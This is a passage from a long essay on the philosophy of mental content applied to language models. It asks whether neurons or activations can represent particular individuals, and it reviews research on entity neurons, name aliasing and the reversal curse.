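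Harding included misrepresentation because she wanted to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that a representation alone explains neither. Someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will keep getting lost, even though the same map gets other people home. Conversely, a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly works well for a driver who never leaves the highways. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation and can't be false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for saying that a model has beliefs, also treats Harding's third criterion as redundant for its purposes.

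Yetman's maps show that accuracy and success do not always go together. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and both maps meet that requirement. The highway map is mostly wrong, and the accurate map would become wrong if the city moved a street.

Yetman can omit the criterion partly because he stays neutral about what language models represent. Omitting it is harder when the question is which individual a state is about. In the case of the two red balls, the competing interpretations differed only in whether the network had made a mistake, so an account that doesn't explain when a state is mistaken gives no way to choose between them.

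### When mistakes trigger the state

Any theory based on information has difficulty explaining mistakes. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The same brain state occurs as when she sees a horse. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, this one seems to represent "horse, or cow at night", and then she hasn't made a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises it for interpretability researchers, using the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry. If the neuron also fires at a picture of an impersonator, a theory based only on correlation implies that it means "Halle Berry or a Halle Berry impersonator".

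Collecting more data wouldn't help. Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, a neuron fires only at the 100 about Barack Obama and the 10 about the Japanese city of Obama. It then carries about 0.42 bits of information about whether a text is about the man, but about 0.50 bits about whether it is about the man or the city. Any state carries the most information about exactly the set of things that trigger it, so if a state's content were whatever it carries the most information about, no state could ever be wrong.

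Harding's tests avoid this result only because the researcher chooses the labels. The neuron gets ten texts wrong if the labels are "Obama" and "not Obama", but none wrong if they are "Obama or the city" and "neither".

A commenter on the dialogue suggested looking at what the system predicts next. If someone who sees the cow considers brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe her state. But if she confidently expects a horse and then shines a flashlight on a cow, she was wrong. The same approach works fairly well for the neuron. If it fires at a text about the city's harbor and the model goes on to mention the White House, the later layers are treating the text as being about the man.

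This tells us how the model uses the neuron, but to call the result a mistake we also need a standard that the model has failed to meet. For a model that predicts text, the obvious standard is the text itself. One participant in the dialogue points out that a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words well. By that standard it hasn't made a mistake, even though the sentence is false.

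### The man, the texts or the string

Even when a neuron fires correctly, its firing has many causes. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) give the example of someone seeing a dog. Light reflects off the dog and forms a pattern on the retina, which leads to activity in the brain. The brain state correlates with the dog, the light and the retinal pattern, so why is it about the dog and not the other two? Philosophers call this the distality problem because they usually want the state to be about the distant object.

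A language model is at the end of a longer chain. Obama did certain things, people saw or heard about them, and some of those people wrote about them. Software then split their texts into tokens, and the first layers of the network combined the tokens' vectors. The neuron could represent the man, what people write about him, or the string "Obama".

Information theory doesn't favor the man. If $W$ is the state of the world, $T$ the text, and $h$ a state that depends on the world only through the text, then

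$$I(W;h) \le I(T;h)$$

because a step in a chain can lose information about the beginning but can't add any. The neuron will therefore always carry at least as much information about texts as about the world. A principle that assigned it whatever it carries the most information about would never get as far as a person.

Experiments can make some of the options less plausible. Since most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name lead to neuron 10941, the neuron probably isn't about one exact string. But these variants all occur in similar surroundings, so the neuron could still be about a pattern in how people write.

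Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and, for a short time, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" during that time gives a false answer but correctly predicts what people write. Whether the internal states behind the answer have failed depends on whether the model is supposed to answer truthfully or predict text.

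### Function from selection

Teleosemantic theories use a system's history to determine what it is supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, while the noise was a side effect, so the heart's function is to pump. A heart that stops has failed at that function, even though hearts do sometimes stop. On a teleosemantic theory, a representation is a state whose function is to carry information about something, and misrepresentation is one kind of malfunction.

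*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies this to language models. Its title adapts the "symbol grounding problem" of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up unfamiliar symbols but would find only more unfamiliar symbols, and would never learn what any of them referred to. A model that works with vectors seems to have the same problem. The published version (2026) gives two conditions for solving it. The model's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information.

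Coelho Mollo and Millière think the causal condition is easy to meet. Models are connected to the world only through people's writing, but most people are connected to enriched uranium in much the same way, and their thoughts are still about it.

The selection condition takes more work. Training does resemble selection, since it strengthens connections that improve the model's performance and weakens others. But during pretraining, when the model learns from a huge collection of text, the quantity it has to reduce is

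$$-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{previous tokens})$$

which depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's proximate function and ask whether its states could also acquire an ultimate function that involves the world.

They find the clearest case in later training, when developers use people's judgments to make a model more helpful and accurate. In one common method, direct preference optimization, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Training then reduces

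$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^{+}$ the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. $\pi$ gives the current model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ those of the model before this stage. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose $x$ is "Where was Barack Obama born?", $y^{+}$ is "Honolulu" and $y^{-}$ is "Nairobi". Training makes "Honolulu" more likely relative to "Nairobi", and strengthens whatever internal states help with that. If the judges chose "Honolulu" because it is true, those states persist partly because they carry correct information about Obama. A model may still give some false answers, because having a function doesn't require always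 performing it.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this puts too much weight on a minor procedure, since pretraining produces most of what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's abilities and the meaning of its states are separate. Many simple animals have meaningful internal states, and an impressive system might have none.

The argument has a more serious limitation for claims about individuals, because Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict it to subjects on which later training has emphasized accuracy. A language model has information about a vast number of people, and developers can have asked judges about only a fraction of them. If a neuron responds to a minor nineteenth-century botanist, probably no judge ever compared two answers about her, so the neuron's function, if it has one, must come from pretraining.

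### Can prediction be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that it sometimes can. Each fact can be described in many ways, so a model can save space by storing the fact and using it to predict all of the descriptions. For example, thousands of differently worded sentences depend on where Obama was born. States that track such facts make prediction more efficient, so training will tend to favor them.

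Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that other researchers trained on lists of Othello moves. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but researchers found directions in its activation space that encode whether each square is empty, holds one of the current player's pieces, or holds one of the opponent's. When they changed the network's encoding of a piece from the opponent's to the current player's, the moves it predicted changed to fit the altered board. Yetman reports that after training on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the model still produced legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, so it can't simply have memorized the moves.

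Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that most writing lacks the strict rules of a board game. Williams is also less willing to say that a purely pretrained model has the task of being accurate, because pretraining rewards a false continuation when it is the most likely one. He grants that such a model might still use facts to produce probable text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start with the correct capital and then choose a plausible error.

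Othello-GPT also shows that this kind of content can be far from singular. If two pairs of people play the same first twenty moves, the network is in the same state for both games. That state might represent the arrangement of pieces on the board, but nothing in training required it to represent one game rather than the other.

### What selection settles

Function gives a reasonable answer to the disjunction problem. If training strengthened the connections to the imaginary Obama neuron because firing on texts about the man improved the model's answers, then firing on texts about the city is a malfunction. But if firing on both kinds of text was useful, the neuron's content covers both. That may be true of the neuron that Yona and colleagues' map assigns to both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. To find out, a researcher would have to know which training examples strengthened the neuron's connections,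 and the finished weights don't record that.

The distality problem is harder. Training on accurate answers seems to favor the man over the texts about him, because an answer about his birthplace is correct only if it matches where he was born. However, judges can reward only what they believe. In Kripke's story, Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and Gödel took the credit. Judges who didn't know this would prefer the answer that Gödel proved it, and training would strengthen the states that led to that answer. Those states would have been selected for agreeing with people's false beliefs about Gödel. A defender can say that the judges were trying to reward truth, just as an animal's ancestors benefited from real food and not from whatever looked like food. But the ancestors benefited because the food they ate was real, whereas the judges would have made the same choices whether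 or not Gödel had proved the theorem.

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak makes a broader version of this complaint. He points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behavior, and that in both cases people decide what counts as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's states represent something simple, such as a temperature, since they already think simple systems can have meaningful states. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) rejects their approach at a more basic level and treats grounding as something achieved by organisms, which encounter a world that matters to them.

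A history of selection also fails to distinguish individuals from the descriptions they fit. Every training example that rewarded information about Obama also rewarded information about the 44th president, so the model would have developed in the same way whichever of the two we say the state was selected for tracking. Coelho Mollo and Millière are not very worried about such cases. They regard theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behavior, and think the traditional concern with making content fully determinate is misguided. In their 2026 post they also suggest that a network's contents may be partly "alien" and not match human concepts. A state could be about something like Obama together with his administration, if that was the most useful unit for predicting text.

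That attitude is sensible if the aim is to explain ordinary behavior. But someone who labels a neuron "Barack Obama" is making a more specific claim, which selection alone doesn't support.

### The model from the swamp

Teleosemantics makes content depend on the past, which creates a well-known problem. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of a living person. This copy, called Swampman, walks and talks like the original but has no history of evolution or learning. Teleosemantics therefore seems to imply that none of his brain states represents anything.

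Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a Swamp LLM, a new network whose randomly set weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers about Obama as the trained model, but they say its states wouldn't be about him, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. In a less extreme case, pretraining alone happens to produce the same weights as pretraining followed by preference tuning. The states of the model without preference tuning would then have only the content that pretraining can provide.

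Harding's tests would give a different result. She specifies the task herself, partly, she says, to avoid the grounding problem. Probes and interventions would all work as well on Swamp LLM as on the trained model, so it would meet all three of her criteria. Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that Swamp LLM represents anything may take this as a reason to prefer her account. But her tests show what a state represents relative to the labels and goals a researcher has chosen, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know what it represents whether or not anyone is studying it.

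The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) influenced most of the accounts in this debate, accepts that Swampman's states at first have no settled content. According to Landau and Keren, he thinks these states can acquire such content once Swampman begins to learn from successes and failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say a short period of further training would begin to give Swamp LLM's states functions.

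This reply makes the consequence easier to accept, and the example is too improbable to matter in practice. A downloaded copy of a model has the same weights because of how the original was trained, so it isn't a Swamp LLM.

### Content from structure

Some philosophers think that at least part of a state's content comes from its relations to other states. A subway map represents a city's stations partly because the connections between its dots match the connections between the stations. More precisely, let $A$ be a set of internal states with a relation $R$ between them, and $B$ a set of things in the world with a relation $S$. A mapping $f$ from $A$ to $B$ is a structural correspondence if

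$$R(a_1,a_2) \text{ holds exactly when } S(f(a_1),f(a_2)) \text{ holds}$$

The relations between representations can be quite different from the relations between the things they represent. Rats have place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighboring locations tend to be strongly connected. The connections between the cells then correspond to distances on the ground.

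Williams reviews several correspondences that researchers have found in language models. In BERT and two similar models, words for similar colors produce similar activations. In Llama 2 and Pythia, probes can recover the locations of places and the dates of events, and an event's position along certain directions in activation space matches its position in time. These correspondences may seem to explain how a text-only model could represent the world, since they don't require direct contact with it.

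Correspondences are so common that if a theory counted every one as a representation, almost any structure would represent almost anything. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids. Following Shea, Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, a requirement he divides into two conditions.

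The system must be causally sensitive to the internal relation. Suppose neurons differ slightly in color, and the differences happen to match something in the world. Since nothing in the brain responds to these colors, the match can't matter. Language models are sensitive to some relations between their vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) extracted a vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the vector is at best part of the mechanism.

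The correspondence must also help explain the system's success. Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models' activations. They then moved the activations for a city away from the city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming its country. Moving them closer to the true coordinates helped a little.

Williams thinks this is the right kind of experiment but doesn't yet settle what the models represent. Names of nearby places also tend to occur in the same texts, so the models might exploit a correspondence with word statistics. He proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the geography or the statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. The best test cases are those where the two differ. For example, writers may well mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with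 Canberra. The measure of success also has to fit the model's training. Chen and colleagues' models had only learned to predict text, so he thinks the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true.

Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models increasingly converge on the same picture of reality. The evidence for it comes from measuring how similar a model's activations are for pairs of inputs, then comparing those similarities across models. The similarities can all match even if both models' activations represent patterns in the data rather than reality. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Much of the apparent convergence disappeared when they corrected for this.

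### A map that fits in two ways

Another problem with structure is that even a perfect match can fail to determine which individual each state refers to. Suppose three villages, Alder, Birch and Cedar, lie in that order from west to east along a straight road, with 5 kilometers between neighbors. A network has three states, $p$, $q$ and $r$, and the distances between them in activation space are proportional to the distances between the villages. The distances match if $p$ stands for Alder, $q$ for Birch and $r$ for Cedar, but they match equally well if $p$ stands for Cedar and $r$ for Alder.

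| States | Distance in activation space | If $p$ is Alder and $r$ is Cedar | If $p$ is Cedar and $r$ is Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 1 | Alder to Birch, 5 km | Cedar to Birch, 5 km |
| $q$ and $r$ | 1 | Birch to Cedar, 5 km | Birch to Alder, 5 km |
| $p$ and $r$ | 2 | Alder to Cedar, 10 km | Cedar to Alder, 10 km |

We can infer from the structure that $q$ stands for Birch, because only Birch is in the middle, but we can't infer which end village $p$ stands for. Measuring the activations more precisely wouldn't help, because both interpretations already fit exactly. The same problem arises whenever we can swap things in the world without changing the relations between them. For example, identical twins have the same parents and birthday, and each is the other's twin. If a network encoded only those facts, a given state could stand for either twin.

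More detail would usually break the symmetry. If Cedar were 7 kilometers from Birch, only one of the two interpretations would fit. But then $p$ would stand for Alder because Alder is the right distance from the other villages, and three villages with the same spacing in another country would match the states just as well. Structure alone therefore works like a description. It applies to whatever fits the pattern, and it can't single out one object when several fit.

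Requiring the system to exploit the correspondence can help decide between the interpretations, depending on the task. If the network only answers questions about how far the end villages are from the middle one, it succeeds equally on either interpretation. Suppose instead it controls a delivery van. State $p$ becomes active when the van is parked in Alder, and to reach the village that $q$ stands for, the network sends the van east. This works because $p$ corresponds to Alder, whereas driving east from Cedar would take the van away from Birch.

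The van's sensors and wheels connect $p$ causally to one particular village, a connection that the map lacked. Place cells have a similar connection, since each is active when the rat is in a certain place. In a text-only model, the word "Alder" in a prompt might activate $p$. That would connect $p$ to the right village, but only because people already use "Alder" as its name, so the account would depend on the chain of use it was supposed to avoid.

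### Reaching one individual

To explain how a state can be about one individual, an account based on information, function or structure therefore has to add a connection that the state has to that individual but not to any duplicate of it. It also needs a reason to count the state as mistaken when something else fits it better.

Training could in principle provide both. Suppose the robot learns to bring back a child's own red ball by getting a reward only for that ball and not for its duplicate, and people often switch the balls' positions while it watches. To succeed, the robot has to follow the child's ball as it moves, so training will favor states that keep their connection to that ball. If the robot loses track and brings the duplicate, it has failed by the standard that shaped those states.

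Language models sometimes learn under a similar pressure. Many texts mention two people with the same name, and a model that mixes them up will predict those texts badly. Training then favors separate states for the two people, as long as the texts about them differ in a way the model can detect. But if writers have confused two people and credited one with the other's life, a model predicts their texts best by repeating the confusion.

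## Stored representations of named individuals in language models

To keep a separate record of each person or place, a language model must distinguish between things that share a name, such as the country and the US state called Georgia. It must also recognize different names for the same thing. If it treats "Obama" and "Barack Obama" as unrelated, it will split what it learns about one man between two records.

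### Sorting mentions by individual

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measures how well five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, handle both problems. The researchers used sentences in which each name was already labeled with the entity it refers to, and recorded the model's activation vector at the name's last token. These models read from left to right, so the vector for a name at the start of a sentence can't reflect the words after it. The researchers therefore entered each sentence twice and used the vector from the name's second occurrence.

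Suppose the sentences mention Joe Biden ten times. Let $C$ be the vectors for those ten mentions, and let $K$ be the cluster that forms around their average. In simplified form, the two measures are

$$\text{purity} = \frac{|K \cap C|}{|K|} \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \frac{|K \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Purity is low if the cluster also includes mentions of other people, and inverse purity is low if many mentions of Biden fall outside it. If 8 of the 10 Biden vectors are in a cluster of 12, purity is 8/12, or 0.67, and inverse purity is 8/10, or 0.8. Sakata and colleagues combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.73.

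Across easy and difficult names, the models' best layers had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of about 0.8 to 0.9 for names that several entities share, and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities with several names. Simpler word vectors that ignore context did much worse. In Llama-2 7B, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, and the score for entities with several names rose from 0.30 to 0.81. The representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the state overlap at layer 0 but are clearly separate by layer 8. In later layers, the scores for entities with several names fall, perhaps because the model is by then computing its prediction of the next word.

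All the models did worse when an entity's names had few letters in common. Llama-2 7B had an F1 score of only 0.5 on names as different as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, which refer to the same basketball team. The model can't infer this from the spelling, so it can learn it only from texts that connect the two names.

These scores show that the activations carry information about which entity a name refers to, which is the first of Harding's criteria for representation, but they provide little evidence about whether the model uses that information. Sakata and colleagues also measured distances after reducing the vectors to 20 dimensions, because even random vectors scored well in thousands of dimensions. They reduced them with linear discriminant analysis, which picks the dimensions that best separate the labeled groups, although the model itself has no such labels.

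Vectors that reflected only the topic of a sentence would also form much the same clusters, because texts about the country of Georgia tend to mention Tbilisi and texts about the state tend to mention Atlanta. A harder test would use people who often appear in the same texts under the same surname, such as Barack and Michelle Obama.

### Searching for one neuron per individual

Yona and colleagues looked for something more specific than a cluster. They chose 200 popular entities, including countries, cities, films and well-known people, and gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron, they recorded the activation $a$ at the last token of the name and compared it with the neuron's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 generic prompts:

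$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They then gave each neuron a stability score, which, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the prompts about one entity. A neuron scores well if it responds strongly to the entity regardless of what the prompt asks. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell.

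However, the score can rank a weak neuron above a strong one. If a neuron has $z$ values of 10 and 12 on two prompts, its score is $11^2/1 = 121$. A neuron with values of 2.00 and 2.02 scores $2.01^2/0.01$, or about 404, although it barely responds to the name. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity and acknowledge that this can make individual results unstable. Among roughly half a million neurons, some will have nearly equal values on both prompts by chance.

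In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works out early on which entity a name refers to. But in those layers, attention has had little chance to bring in information from the rest of the prompt, so a neuron's response to "Trump" will be similar after "The origin of" and after "The role of". That alone would make the stability score favor early layers. Changing the neurons' activations provides stronger evidence.

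### Turning the neuron down and up

In the first experiment, Yona and colleagues multiplied a candidate neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance, with its performance on unfamiliar names as the baseline. At a factor of −3, recall about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while recall about Trump fell only to 0.996. A candidate passed the test if suppressing it substantially damaged recall about its own entity without disrupting the model generally. Across the 200 entities, 131 candidates passed, but these covered only 26 of the 48 people. The candidates for Mark Twain and George W. Bush failed.

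Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons are necessary for recall, but this goes somewhat beyond the result. A factor of 0 would remove the neuron's contribution, whereas a factor of −3 reverses and triples it. If other neurons also signal that the text is about Obama, the reversed contribution could cancel theirs too. The experiment shows that the neuron writes something that matters for Obama in particular, but the model might still be capable of recall without it.

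The second experiment tests whether one neuron is enough to make the model recall facts about an entity when the entity's name is missing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the model's vector at X to the average for many entities, and then set the Obama neuron to a value based on its response to Obama's name. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

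Even with the real name in the question, the model met this standard for only 109 of 262 questions, so Yona and colleagues focused on those. Injecting the right neuron recovered 69 of the 109 answers (63.3%). The model got only two (1.8%) with the average vector alone, and also two when the researchers injected a neuron belonging to another entity. The result with the other entity's neuron shows that a strong push in just any direction doesn't recover the answers.

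The average vector already gives later layers the information that X is an entity of some kind, so the neuron only has to indicate which one. Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from its average, and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a single fixed strength would.

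One number can determine whose spouse the model names, as the label of a mental file would. But this doesn't show whether the neuron stands for Obama or for whoever was the 44th president, because the questions have the same answers either way.

### Other models and other forms of a name

The neurons survive some further training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model that its developers trained to follow instructions, has the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Other models gave weaker results. In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of the 131 neurons that passed the suppression test also passed an injection test, but Yona and colleagues found far fewer in models from other developers:

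| Model | Neurons that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, passed injection | Same neuron for other forms of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

In OLMo-7B, which did best on injection, suppressing one entity's neuron also hurt recall about the entity used for comparison. Entity cells may therefore be partly specific to the Qwen models. All 200 entities are popular, so the results don't show whether a model would have such a neuron for an obscure person.

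The last column matters most for the claim that the neurons stand for individuals and not for words. Yona and colleagues illustrate this claim for Qwen2.5-7B with only three entities. The misspellings of "Barack Obama" are the weakest example because they still look much like the original. The FBI and Paris are more convincing, because the FBI's abbreviation and full name have no word in common, and Paris's name led to the same neuron in several scripts.

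The full list of neurons is less clear. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, and so do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". But not every neuron simply detects the last word of a name, because "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons.

### Two names for one planet

People have often connected "FBI" with "Federal Bureau of Investigation" in writing, so a model has had many opportunities to learn that they go together. It is less obvious what happens when nobody has connected two names for the same thing. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus before they learned that both were the planet Venus. Philosophers use this example to show that someone can understand two names without realizing that they refer to the same thing.

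A model trained only on texts from before people discovered that the evening star and the morning star are both Venus would probably have one state that leads to facts about the evening and another that leads to facts about the morning. Its vectors for the two names would form separate clusters, so inverse purity for Venus would be low, and a search for entity cells would probably find two different neurons.

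Yet on Evans's account, both states would be about Venus, because Venus is the source of the information in each. Clustering tests whether a model treats two mentions as about the same thing, not whether they are. Conversely, if writers had mixed up two people, a model might have a single neat cluster whose information came from both.

Language models often fail to connect different names for the same individual. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. They took the names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the right article. Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but identified Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as an actor. Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model got José García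 Castro's sport wrong but answered correctly when the question used the name Pepillo II.

In a preliminary test of 14,489 pairs of questions, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of pairs. In most of these failures, it was right under the title of the Wikipedia article and wrong under the alternative name. This happened in about 40% of the pairs where it answered correctly under the title. None of the 13 models in the main experiment, including GPT-4o-mini, was fully consistent. Their consistency was high when names differed in punctuation or accents, and lowest for aliases and abbreviations.

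Nishida and colleagues found that a model's accuracy under a given name depends on how often the entity appeared in training under all its names, as well as on how often that name appeared. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between accuracy and the entity's total frequency was 0.142 after they controlled for the frequency of the name. If the model kept a completely separate store for each name, only that name's frequency should matter. The correlation is small, but it suggests that what a model learns under one name is partly available under others.

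However, when asked directly about pairs of names, for example whether NYT is an initialism for *The New York Times*, Pythia-12B had an accuracy of 0.522, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Its output was yes for only a third of the true pairs. So the overlap between names probably doesn't come from the model explicitly retrieving the fact that they are equivalent.

Similar problems occur between writing systems. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports that starting a model's reasoning with the key entity's name in the question's original language raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when the question was in a different script from the original, and by 0.5 points otherwise. Failure to match the names is therefore part of the difficulty, though the gain is small.

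The way texts mention someone may also affect what the model learns about that person. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that for facts that occurred often in training, models answered correctly slightly more often when the texts used explicit names such as "Donald Trump", and slightly less often when more of the texts used "the 47th president" or "he". People can usually add what they read about "he" to what they know about Trump, but a model in training may not always do so.

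### Facts that work in only one direction

Even if a model has one vector for each person, it may link two people in only one direction. A language model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often fails to output "Tom Smith" when asked who Mary Stone's husband is. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

Wang and Sun trace the reversal curse to the way models represent entities in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). They suggest that a model forms one representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name, and uses a different one in its upper layers when it predicts her name as an answer. Training on the sentence about Tom would therefore change the second representation without connecting it to the first. On this explanation, a single name can raise a problem like that of Hesperus and Phosphorus.

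Wang and Sun tested this by giving each entity its own vector from the start, so that a small transformer didn't have to identify entities from their names. The transformer then learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking, so it would be 1 if the correct answer always came first.

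Names that look alike cause another difficulty. Let $a$ and $b$ be the model's vectors for two people, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the patterns of neuron activity that produce them. If the model learns about both people in one training step of size $\eta$, with $L$ measuring its error, then in simplified form the first person's vector changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

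The first term is the change that would improve predictions about the first person. The second comes from the other person and is larger when the two activity patterns overlap more, which tends to happen when the names are similar. Learning about Tom Smith can therefore disturb what the model has stored about Tom Stone. In experiments with made-up two-part names, performance got steadily worse as more entities shared a first or last name.

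Wang and Sun improved the model's performance by adding memory layers that keep entities more separate. Such layers might be a drawback when one thing has several names, since a design that helps the model distinguish Tom Smith from Tom Stone may also keep it from connecting Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus.

The reversal curse persists in much larger models, but mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts when given the original text that preceded them. Without step-by-step reasoning, however, they couldn't reliably answer differently worded questions about 25–33% of the facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65%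 of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

Questions that reversed a fact were harder for the models than direct ones, but the difference disappeared when the models could choose from several answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the information and can't always retrieve it. The models may still store the fact in a form that works better in one direction. When the question is which band first played at a particular venue, one of the choices contains the name "Oasis", so a model can start from Oasis and check where the band first played.

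Some training methods remove much of the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary training, in which a model predicts the next token, with methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in. Ordinary training left accuracy on reversed facts near zero. On facts about fictional celebrities, one masking method raised accuracy to 45%, and another, which used a different kind of model, raised it to 86.4%.

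Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that these models had a single representation of each fact. The states for "A > B" and "B < A" were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't reliably distinguish these pairs from pairs of different facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. However, they recorded the states just before the model produced B in one case and A in the other. States that lead to different answers could differ a good deal even if they drew on one stored fact, so the two directions may be less separate than they appear.

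### Learning that Hesperus is Phosphorus

If a model stores what it has learned under the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" separately and then reads "Hesperus is Phosphorus", it could merge the two stores, making all of that information available under both names, or it could keep them separate and learn only how to get from one name to the other. Either way, both names refer to Venus before and after. The identity, which Kripke considered necessary if true, doesn't depend on how the model is organized.

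Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, give some reason to expect the second outcome. They trained models on several artificial versions of English text that differed only in their tokens, so the word "apple" might have up to eight unrelated tokens. The models learned each version largely from scratch, even though they could have saved a great deal of space by treating the versions as one language.

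Howe and Wingate then added passages that gave the same text in two versions. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but they began to share what they had learned across versions only when there were many versions and enough paired text. A merged solution was possible, because models that started with identical vectors for matching tokens performed as well as a model with one version, but training did not find it. Their largest model had about a billion parameters, and much larger ones may merge more readily.

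Some identity statements can help a language model answer reversed questions, even when they add no new facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) trained a model on randomly paired husbands and wives, and on parents and children. It added statements that amount to "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which is true no matter whom Alice married. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to nearly 50%. The added statements train the model to get from a description of Alice's husband back to Alice, as the reversed question also requires.

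A researcher could use similar methods to find out whether a model had merged Hesperus and Phosphorus. She would start with a small model that had learned different facts under each name, train it on the identity statement, and then ask it questions about Phosphorus that require facts it had learned only under "Hesperus". Correct answers wouldn't be enough to show a merger, because the model could be translating from one name to the other. She would also have to suppress whatever the model uses to retrieve the Hesperus facts when the prompt contains "Hesperus". If this also removed facts originally learned under "Phosphorus", that would suggest that the model keeps both sets of facts in a single store.

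### One neuron or a whole profile

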